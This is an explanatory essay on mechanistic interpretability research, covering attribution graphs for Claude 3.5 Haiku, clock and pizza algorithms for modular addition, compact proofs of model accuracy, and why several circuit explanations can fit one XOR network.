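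In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the name circuit through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of text, around the time the models learned the task. Later in training, some heads stopped doing their jobs and others took over, but the steps stayed much the same. The steps were also similar in small and large models, although the larger ones used more components. A description of the heads' roles would therefore stay mostly true during training, even after a list of the heads had gone out of date.

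A head that does the same thing in two models can help one and hinder the other. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, so they lower the score of the right name too. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative head attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's score, which makes it the most important head in the circuit. Tigges and colleagues found that similar heads also help the Pythia models.

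### A replacement for Claude's neurons

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits made of features instead of whole attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

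A sparse autoencoder copies activations, but these researchers wanted to know how one feature leads to another. They therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts what each layer of neurons will output from what goes into the layers. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

*ŷ*ℓ = *D*₁→ℓ *z*₁ + *D*₂→ℓ *z*₂ + … + *D*ℓ→ℓ *z*ℓ

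where *z*₁ is how active each first-layer feature is, *D*₁→ℓ is what those features add to layer ℓ, and so on. As in an autoencoder, training keeps most features inactive on any given token. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Putting these features in place of the neurons gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model.

In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original for only half of a set of test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features missed. If a layer outputs 10 and the features predict 8, the error node adds 2. They also fix every attention head's attention pattern to the one in the original model. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two work in the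 same way, because adding back the errors would correct even a very bad replacement.

The researchers draw an attribution graph from this adjusted model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the source's activation times the weight between source and target. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature also contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.2, the target's total input is 3.

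The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. To measure each node's influence on the output, they rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, multiply the edges along each path to the output, and add up the results. If one feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a second feature, which supplies 0.6 of the input to the output, the first feature's influence through that path is 0.3. The researchers then remove nodes and edges with little influence. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Finally, they group similar features by hand.

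### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". That group and the "Texas" features then activated "say Austin". In the other, "Dallas" features had direct positive edges to "Austin".

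Because the graph describes the replacement, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself, after they had labeled and grouped the features. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other states' capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku gave an answer that was not a capital.

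The researchers also used a matching prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the original Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced Sacramento, so the swap is strong evidence that Haiku didn't rely only on a shortcut. It doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. The researchers also intervened forcefully, inhibiting features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, which may never occur naturally. Still, random disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had swapped in.

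The example also depends on labels that fit this prompt. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas. That detail is irrelevant to finding the state capital but could matter a lot in a text about a Texas court.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. Even in these cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Sometimes error nodes predominate. For example, when someone asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal to its source.

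The most serious gap in the graphs is that they don't explain attention. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted "Sally" at the end, but not why the model attended to that word rather than another. Induction heads would explain this, but the method takes the attention patterns as given. When Haiku chooses option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

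For this reason, the method would probably explain little about the John and Mary example. Nearly everything in the name circuit helps direct the name movers' attention, which a graph would take as given. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, explained the attention but left out the neurons.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. The name circuit summarises thousands of sentences, but the Dallas graph doesn't show how Haiku finds other capitals. Comparing graphs is hard because their features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, but many connect features that are never active together, which makes the weights hard to interpret.

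Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the replacement model predicts the effects of interventions on the real model. One layer after a change, the predicted and actual effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so a short link such as Dallas to Texas is more trustworthy than a long chain.

### Taking the weights apart

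Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. They object that a transcoder computes differently from the network it replaces, so it is hard to tell which weights carry out a step or how to edit them.

Their method writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

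Each piece reads the activations in one direction, *v*, and writes its result in another, *u*. For example, weights that turn (*x*, *y*) into (2*x*, 3*y*) are the sum of a piece that gives (2*x*, 0) and one that gives (0, 3*y*). If *y* is zero for some input, the second piece adds nothing, so researchers can remove it without changing the output for that input.

Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces with the aim that only a few matter for any one input and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the result. Suppose two supposedly unimportant pieces contribute 5 and −5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one shifts the result by 5, so at least one of them mattered. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test could have missed such a pair because it ablated everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues search during training for the removals that do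 the most damage, similar to the targeted search that exposed gaps in the name circuit.

The method works on attention as well as neurons, so it offers a way to study what attribution graphs leave out. In attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads. Two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". If this is common, whole heads may not have been the right parts to use for the name circuit either. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to trace how a model chooses a possessive pronoun and closes a bracket. They edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

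So far, they have done this for a four-layer model with 67 million weights, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They also concede that the method assumes networks outside toy examples have separate mechanisms.

### The contrast behind each experiment

A list of the heads in the name circuit, each labelled with what it attends to, would be equally true of a model that answers "John". It would include the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that copy a name, but it wouldn't show whether repetition makes the copying heads avoid a name or seek it. Either is realistic, since GPT-2 medium uses repetition in both ways. The connection between the two groups of heads, and whether it raises or lowers attention, explains why the answer is "Mary".

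In the Dallas example, swapping Texas for California explains why Haiku says Austin rather than Sacramento. It doesn't explain why Haiku names a capital at all, because Haiku names one in both cases. Inhibiting "say a capital" addresses why Haiku names a capital, but doesn't help explain which one.

Lindsey and colleagues call some features "boring", such as those that represent only that the text is about numbers when the model is doing addition. These features help explain why the model answers with a number rather than a word. They are boring only because the researchers wanted to know why it gave one number rather than another.

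Sometimes the relevant feature is inactive, so a graph of active features omits it. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The features were active for Batkin but not for Jordan, which helps explain why Haiku answers questions about Jordan instead of declining.

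## Two algorithms for modular addition built from similar parts

Claude has too many possible inputs for anyone to check a proposed mechanism against all of them. Researchers can check every input for small networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. On a clock, where *p* is 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1. If *p* is 113, there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to check.

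In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer of attention and 512 neurons on 30 per cent of these pairs. It quickly got the training pairs right but kept failing on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

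### Numbers as points on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as points on several circles. On each circle, the number *a* has the coordinates

(cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. If *k* is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. If *k* is 17, each step from one number to the next is 17 times as large, so the numbers are in a different order. The network mainly used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

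Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. The network has the coordinates rather than the angles, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

If *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, each number is 30 degrees from the next. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1.

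The last step compares this point with each candidate answer *c*:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

The result is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. The network adds up these scores over its frequencies.

Five terms of this form, one for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by ablation. Ten directions in the space of neuron activations carry the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) for the five frequencies. The network's prediction error fell by half when the researchers kept only those directions, and rose to 5.27 when they removed only those, worse than the 4.7 that guessing would give.

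This is strong evidence that the network computes cos *w*(*a* + *b*) and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) somewhere before its output. It is weaker evidence of how the network gets them from the separate points for *a* and *b*. Nanda and colleagues attribute that step to the attention heads and the neurons together.

### Averaging the points instead

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can take that step in more than one way. They trained one-layer transformers with *p* = 59, some with ordinary attention and others with fixed attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Two networks that they examined closely, one of each kind, learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. The one with ordinary attention seemed to multiply coordinates as in the identities above, a method they call the clock algorithm. An attention head can multiply because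 it applies weights to the tokens, and those weights also depend on the tokens.

Fixed attention can only add. The second network therefore averaged the two points, which gives their midpoint:

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. With *p* = 12, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, half of the 30 degrees for the number 1. The midpoint of 4 and 9, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees, on the other side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza, so Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm.

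To get the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle and ignore which side of the centre it is on. Neurons can do both by using absolute values, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) and

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

The approximation is rough. At 30 degrees, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 0.5. Zhong and colleagues studied in detail the weights of a simpler network without attention. That network used 44 neurons for one of its circles and got a much closer approximation.

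Doubling the angle doesn't restore the midpoint's length, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. The scores for a candidate *c* are therefore

clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Suppose *p* is 59 and *k* is 1. The pairs (30, 30) and (45, 15) both add up to 60, which leaves a remainder of 1. The clock gives the answer 1 a score of 1 for both pairs. The pizza also gives it a score of 1 for (30, 30), because the two points and their midpoint coincide. But the points for 45 and 15 are almost opposite each other, so the extra factor, |cos(30π/59)|, is only about 0.027. The right answer still scores highest, but the pizza's scores for all the candidates are so close to zero that a tiny error could change which is highest.

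### How several frequencies cover the gaps

Zhong and colleagues' pizza network used circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The frequency-17 circle is weakest when the numbers differ by 26 or 33, the frequency-3 circle when they differ by 10 or 49, and the frequency-44 circle when they differ by 2 or 57. For (45, 15), which differ by 30, the three factors are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.39. If the circles count equally, the right answer scores 0.91 in total and the best wrong answer 0.70. This lead of 0.21 is much larger than the lead of 0.00015 that the frequency-1 circle gives on its own.

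Using several frequencies also helps the clock, although it has no weak pairs. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only one circle in each network's representation of the numbers. The pizza network got only 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The clock network also made mistakes, but they didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, the pizza network got more than 90 per cent right and the clock network got everything right.

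The pizza network learned three more circles, each of which works best for pairs that are nearly opposite on one of the main three. These extra circles hardly affected the trained network's answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the circles helped early in training and that further training shrank their influence.

### Telling a pizza from a clock

An inventory of either network would include points on circles, neurons that each work mostly with one circle, and output weights arranged in matching circles. The networks differ in how they are organised. Before the neurons act, one multiplies the coordinates and the other adds them. Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures to detect this difference.

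Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in the first number's coordinates and in the second's. If a network adds the two sets of coordinates first, the same change to either has the same effect, but if it multiplies them, the effects differ. For example, in the product 2 × 5, raising the 2 by 0.1 adds 0.5, while raising the 5 by 0.1 adds 0.2. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of slopes was 0.99 for the pizza network and 0.33 for the clock network.

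Distance irrelevance uses only the scores that the network gives to right answers:

average spread among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b* ÷ spread among all pairs

An ideal pizza network would have a value of 0, because its score for the right answer depends only on the difference between the two inputs. The actual pizza network had a value of 0.17, and the clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat a low value as the decisive sign of a pizza, and they rule out a clock if the gradients are symmetric.

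They also compared the two formulas directly. For each circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Both formulas contain the same cosine, so a network that follows one will partly fit the other. The much better fit of the pizza formula counts against the clock. Without that comparison, 75 per cent might have passed as decent support for the clock.

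### Which networks learn which algorithm

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention, using a setting that ran from 0 (all fixed) to 1 (all ordinary). Networks with low settings mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with high settings mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks the change came at a higher setting, perhaps because their layers of neurons are more capable and attention contributes relatively less.

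A network's design doesn't fully determine which algorithm it learns. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a very wide network with fully ordinary attention that counted as a pizza by both measures. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. In one network that ended up as a clock, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

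These results apply only to networks that put the numbers on circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers did so, and about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The others also learned the task but arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not establish how those networks work. Circles also appear in networks other than transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, which generates images, learned periodic features and combined them through trigonometric identities when trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

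### The case for a single algorithm

Two papers from 2025 argue that clocks and pizzas are variants of a single algorithm.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both algorithms to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A network can't split the task up exactly like this because 59 is prime. But a neuron with one frequency is active only for sums that lie close together on that frequency's circle, so its activity roughly narrows down the answer. Several frequencies together identify it.

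McCracken and colleagues found that a simple formula described most neurons in the first layer well, whether the network was a clock, a pizza or a network without attention. The input to such a neuron is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*:

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*)

where *φ* and *ψ* shift the two waves. When *p* was 66, which does have factors, the networks preferred frequencies that divide it exactly, as one would expect if they were approximating the theorem.

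They also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. For *p* = 59, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every wrong answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For *p* = 3,481, the square of 59, seven are enough. The calculation uses the clock's formula and leaves out the pizza's extra factor, but in trained networks of all three kinds, the number of frequencies grew slowly with *p*, roughly as predicted.

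McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the clock and the pizza differ in their details, and compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They plotted the shape that the inputs to all the neurons sharing a frequency make over every pair of numbers. If *φ* and *ψ* are equal in each neuron, the shape is a flat disc made of midpoints, as in the pizza algorithm. If they are unrelated, it is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two numbers separate. Neither shape is the clock's circle. When they tested the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, it produced a disc almost identical to the pizza network's. Hundreds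 of newly trained networks with fixed or ordinary attention gave similar results. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them, typically produced a torus.

This is good evidence that the networks Zhong and colleagues called clocks do not finish the multiplication in their attention heads. It is compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues found, because they mainly tested the neurons' outputs, whereas the disc appears in the inputs.

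Networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated Zhong and colleagues' measurements and calculated how far apart the results for the two kinds were, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was only 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, compared with about 1.35 for the two most dissimilar designs. They describe the two kinds of attention as very close under all the measures, which is hard to reconcile with 0.78. They point out that the results overlap, so neither measure always distinguishes the two kinds. They also found that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention receive a term that depends directly on *a* + *b*, so attention performs a little of the multiplication.

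### How finely to describe a network

Whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on the level of description. All networks that have learned the task compute the same remainder, though two trained from different starting weights almost never match in every detail. The papers disagree about a level of description between these two extremes.

The choice of description can also hide a similarity. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that learn to multiply numbers and keep the remainder show only a few frequencies when the numbers are arranged in the order that suits multiplication. These networks had seemed to use a messier method, with nearly all frequencies present, which the paper attributes to researchers arranging the numbers in the order that suits addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. For example, with *p* = 11,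 the number 8 is 2³ and 5 leaves the same remainder as 2⁴. Adding the exponents gives 2⁷, or 128, which leaves a remainder of 7, the same as 8 × 5 = 40.

A shared description can also leave out something that matters. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue, correctly, that the disc and the torus belong to one family, since flattening a torus in a certain way gives the disc. But the flattening sends all pairs of opposite points to the centre of the disc, whatever their sums. With *p* = 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums and are separate on the torus, but both have their midpoint at the centre of the disc.

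An experiment can therefore reveal the difference between clock and pizza. After Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, only one of the two networks made mistakes that depended on the difference between the numbers being added. We need the pizza's extra factor to explain why a damaged network fails on (45, 15) rather than (30, 30), but the account that clocks and pizzas share is probably enough to explain why an intact network answers 1 rather than 2. The experiment doesn't show that trained networks fall into two separate kinds. The hybrids and the overlapping measurements suggest a range, with the pure clock as an extreme that training may never reach.

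### Shorter proofs from better understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure how much an explanation contributes by using it to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Someone who doesn't understand the network can prove this by running it on every input, but that proof is very long. A good explanation should allow a much shorter one.

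Their task was to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This is easier to do with attention alone than modular addition is, because the network only has to select one number and copy it, rather than combine two numbers into a third. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no layers of neurons, and all of them worked in much the same way. Raising a number by 1 made the head give it about 3.4 times as much weight, so the head attended mostly to the largest number and copied it to the output.

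One kind of proof runs a network on all 16.8 million inputs. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. A second kind uses the fact that attention mixes information from the four positions in a simple way. To cover the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, it is enough to check sequences made up of the largest number (50), the last number (31) and at most one of the others. This takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. A third kind also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It takes about 2 million operations, but the best version guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

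The guarantee falls because Gross and colleagues assume in their proofs that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible, rather than ablating those parts in the usual way. A wrong explanation can therefore produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

Measuring understanding requires considering both a proof's length and its guarantee, since proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work. The method can also underrate a good explanation. Small irregularities in a network's weights mostly cancel out in practice, but unless someone can explain why, the proof has to assume that they add up. In some of the shortest proofs, this assumption reduced the guarantee to almost nothing. Gross and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in networks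 with more layers, and acknowledge that their proofs led to no new insights into how the networks work.

In principle, the same approach could show how much the difference between a clock and a pizza matters. A proof for *p* = 59 would have to show that the right answer's lead over every wrong answer is larger than any error the network makes in following its formula. In a clock, the lead depends only on how far the wrong answer is from the right one, so there are 58 leads to check. In a pizza, it also depends on the distance between the two numbers being added, which can take 30 values, so a straightforward proof would have to check 1,740 leads.

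## One XOR network and the many explanations that fit it

When *p* is 2, modular addition has only four pairs of inputs. The sum of 0 and 1 is 1 in either order, while 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 both leave a remainder of 0. This function is called XOR, short for "exclusive or", because the answer is 1 if either input is 1 but not both.

The university course page *The XOR Problem* proves that a single neuron cannot compute XOR if it outputs 1 when its weighted sum plus its bias is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Call its weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and its bias *b*. To output 0 for (0, 0), the neuron needs a negative *b*. To output 1 when only one input is 1, it needs *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* to be at least zero. Adding these two sums shows that *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is at least −*b*, which is positive. The neuron therefore outputs 1 for (1, 1), where XOR is 0.

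Hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the output, solve the problem. *Breaking Through*, from the same course, explains that they turn the inputs into new numbers that make the two kinds of case separable. For inputs *x* and *y*, a network might have these four:

*A* = max(0, *x* + *y*)

*B* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

*C* = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*D* = max(0, *y* − *x*)

Its output is *A* − 2*B* + *C* + *D*, and it answers 1 if the output is above 0.5.

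| *x* | *y* | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Same behaviour, different weights

Listing the neurons in another order, each with its own weights, changes the inventory but does not change the network's answers. Three hidden neurons have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, and four have 24. The answers also stay the same if one multiplies the weights and bias going into *B* by 10, which makes its activation 10 times as large, and changes its outgoing weight from −2 to −0.2. Any positive factor works if one divides the outgoing weight by it, so infinitely many lists of weights describe networks that behave identically.

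These differences are harmless because *B* still cancels the contribution of *A* when both inputs are 1. The definition of identifiability in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) requires a single best explanation, but allows for differences like these if researchers have agreed beforehand to ignore them. But renumbering or rescaling neurons could not remove the difference between the clock and the pizza.

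### Two circuits, and two readings of one circuit

A more serious difficulty appears when we ablate neurons. *A* and *B* still give the right answer for all four inputs when we set *C* and *D* to zero, and so do *C* and *D* when we set *A* and *B* to zero. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons, counting the empty one, six compute XOR: these two pairs, the whole network, and the sets *ABC*, *ABD* and *BCD*.

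Suppose we settle on *C* and *D*. We might say that the output is 1 when *C* or *D* is active, or that it is 1 only when exactly one of them is. Both readings fit every row of the table, because *C* and *D* are never active together. But if we force both to 1, their sum is 2 and the network outputs 1, so only the "or" reading is right.

Having several circuits is different from having several readings of one circuit. The two circuits are compatible because the network contains both, and a complete account can mention both. But the two readings imply different outcomes if *C* and *D* were both active, and only an experiment outside the network's normal operation can decide between them.

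### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained XOR networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. They distinguished two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret it. In "what-then-where", they start with an algorithm and search the network's activations for places that could implement it.

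With the first strategy, they found 85 circuits in one network that computed XOR perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. With the second, they tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

A mapping has to pass tests that use a form of activation patching. Suppose the algorithm computes whether either input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 for "either but not both". In the four-neuron network above, someone might map "either" to *A* and "both" to *B*. If that mapping is right, copying *A*'s activation from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output to 0. But *D* is still active, so the network outputs 1 and the mapping fails. Mapping "either" to *A*, *C* and *D* together passes every such test.

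These tests exclude some rival explanations but can still leave more than one. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations, but they could map only four of the 56 formulas they tried onto the network.

The raw counts probably overstate the disagreement. Four of the six circuits in the four-neuron network just add neurons to a smaller circuit that already works, and some of the 45,543 interpretations may differ in equally minor ways. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, says many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for faithfulness and minimality.

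### Stricter tests

Adding criteria, such as a preference for simplicity, may still leave more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network in which two neurons each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Each neuron alone reproduces the network's behaviour. The neurons play identical roles, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between them.

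More interventions show which explanation is right. If we force one neuron to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. Someone who thought only the other neuron mattered would not have predicted this. Only the explanation that includes both neurons correctly predicts every such case.

The same test on the XOR network rules out five of the six circuits, leaving only the whole network. With inputs (0, 0), forcing *A*, *C* or *D* to 1 makes the network output 1, so a circuit that omits any of them makes a wrong prediction. That result is acceptable with four neurons, but in a language model, a test that only the whole network can pass would leave researchers with the list of components they started with. The paper also concedes that nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing circuits in a large network.

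Researchers also have to limit how complicated a mapping may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted mappings can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In its experiments, even networks with random weights got nearly perfect scores. Presumably, a sufficiently complicated mapping can itself perform the computation it is supposed to find in the network. Many researchers allow only linear mappings, but according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some critics think this is too permissive and others think it is too restrictive.

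### Circuits that change with the sample

Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, but researchers can check whether they find the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights. They resampled the example sentences 100 times, searched for a circuit each time, and compared the results with the Jaccard index:

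connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

If one circuit has connections 1, 2 and 3, and another has 1, 2 and 4, the index is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The average was 0.561. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the figure is above 0.8.

An unstable result doesn't prove that several explanations fit equally well. Identifiability concerns what researchers could establish with unlimited data, but some of this instability may come from small samples and approximate methods. The measured effect of a connection also varies from sentence to sentence, even when researchers calculate it exactly.

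In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a better way to score connections. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, so some of the instability was avoidable. But the models often used different circuits for differently worded sentences. When GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common.

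The model seems to handle the two kinds of sentence differently, so this is not a case of rival explanations for one behaviour. It is a mistake to expect a single circuit just because people see a single task.

### What all the circuits share

Accepting only what the working circuits have in common would leave no explanation of the XOR network, because the pair *A* and *B* shares no neuron with the pair *C* and *D*.

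Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked in GPT-2 for a core shared by different circuits for the John and Mary task. They searched for one circuit, then for another with a penalty for reusing connections. Each circuit always preferred the right name when everything else was set to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared 96. After 20 searches, 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. The penalty encouraged the circuits to differ, but 20 searches without it still produced circuits with only 20 connections in common.

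Removing all of the first circuit's connections leaves 93 per cent of the second's in place, but the model then gets only 46 per cent of sentences right. The two circuits are therefore not backups for each other, and a circuit that works when everything else is off may not work inside the full model.

The 11 connections in the shared core got more than 90 per cent of sentences right on their own, and just three of them got 86.7 per cent. Those three lead from the input through the first layer of neurons to one attention head and then to the output. No connection in this circuit controls where the head attends, so it presumably averages over the whole sentence, where "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. If the head lowers the scores of the names it attends to, as the negative name movers do, it would lower the score of "John" more. This would amount to counting names, which is quite different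 from the directed attention that Wang and colleagues traced.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31 per cent. Chen and colleagues rightly conclude that no single connection is indispensable, but the model clearly depends on the three as a group. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for how models represent whether a thing is alive. In four models, the largest with about 4 billion weights, disrupting the 20 top-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to less than 0.1. So looking for what circuits share may work better for groups of connections than for individual ones.

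### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough, even if it isn't unique, if it lets people predict and manipulate the network. They also discuss stricter criteria for anyone who thinks that understanding requires uniqueness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports the pragmatic view more firmly, and adds that researchers who believe a network implements one true algorithm still need evidence that singles that algorithm out.

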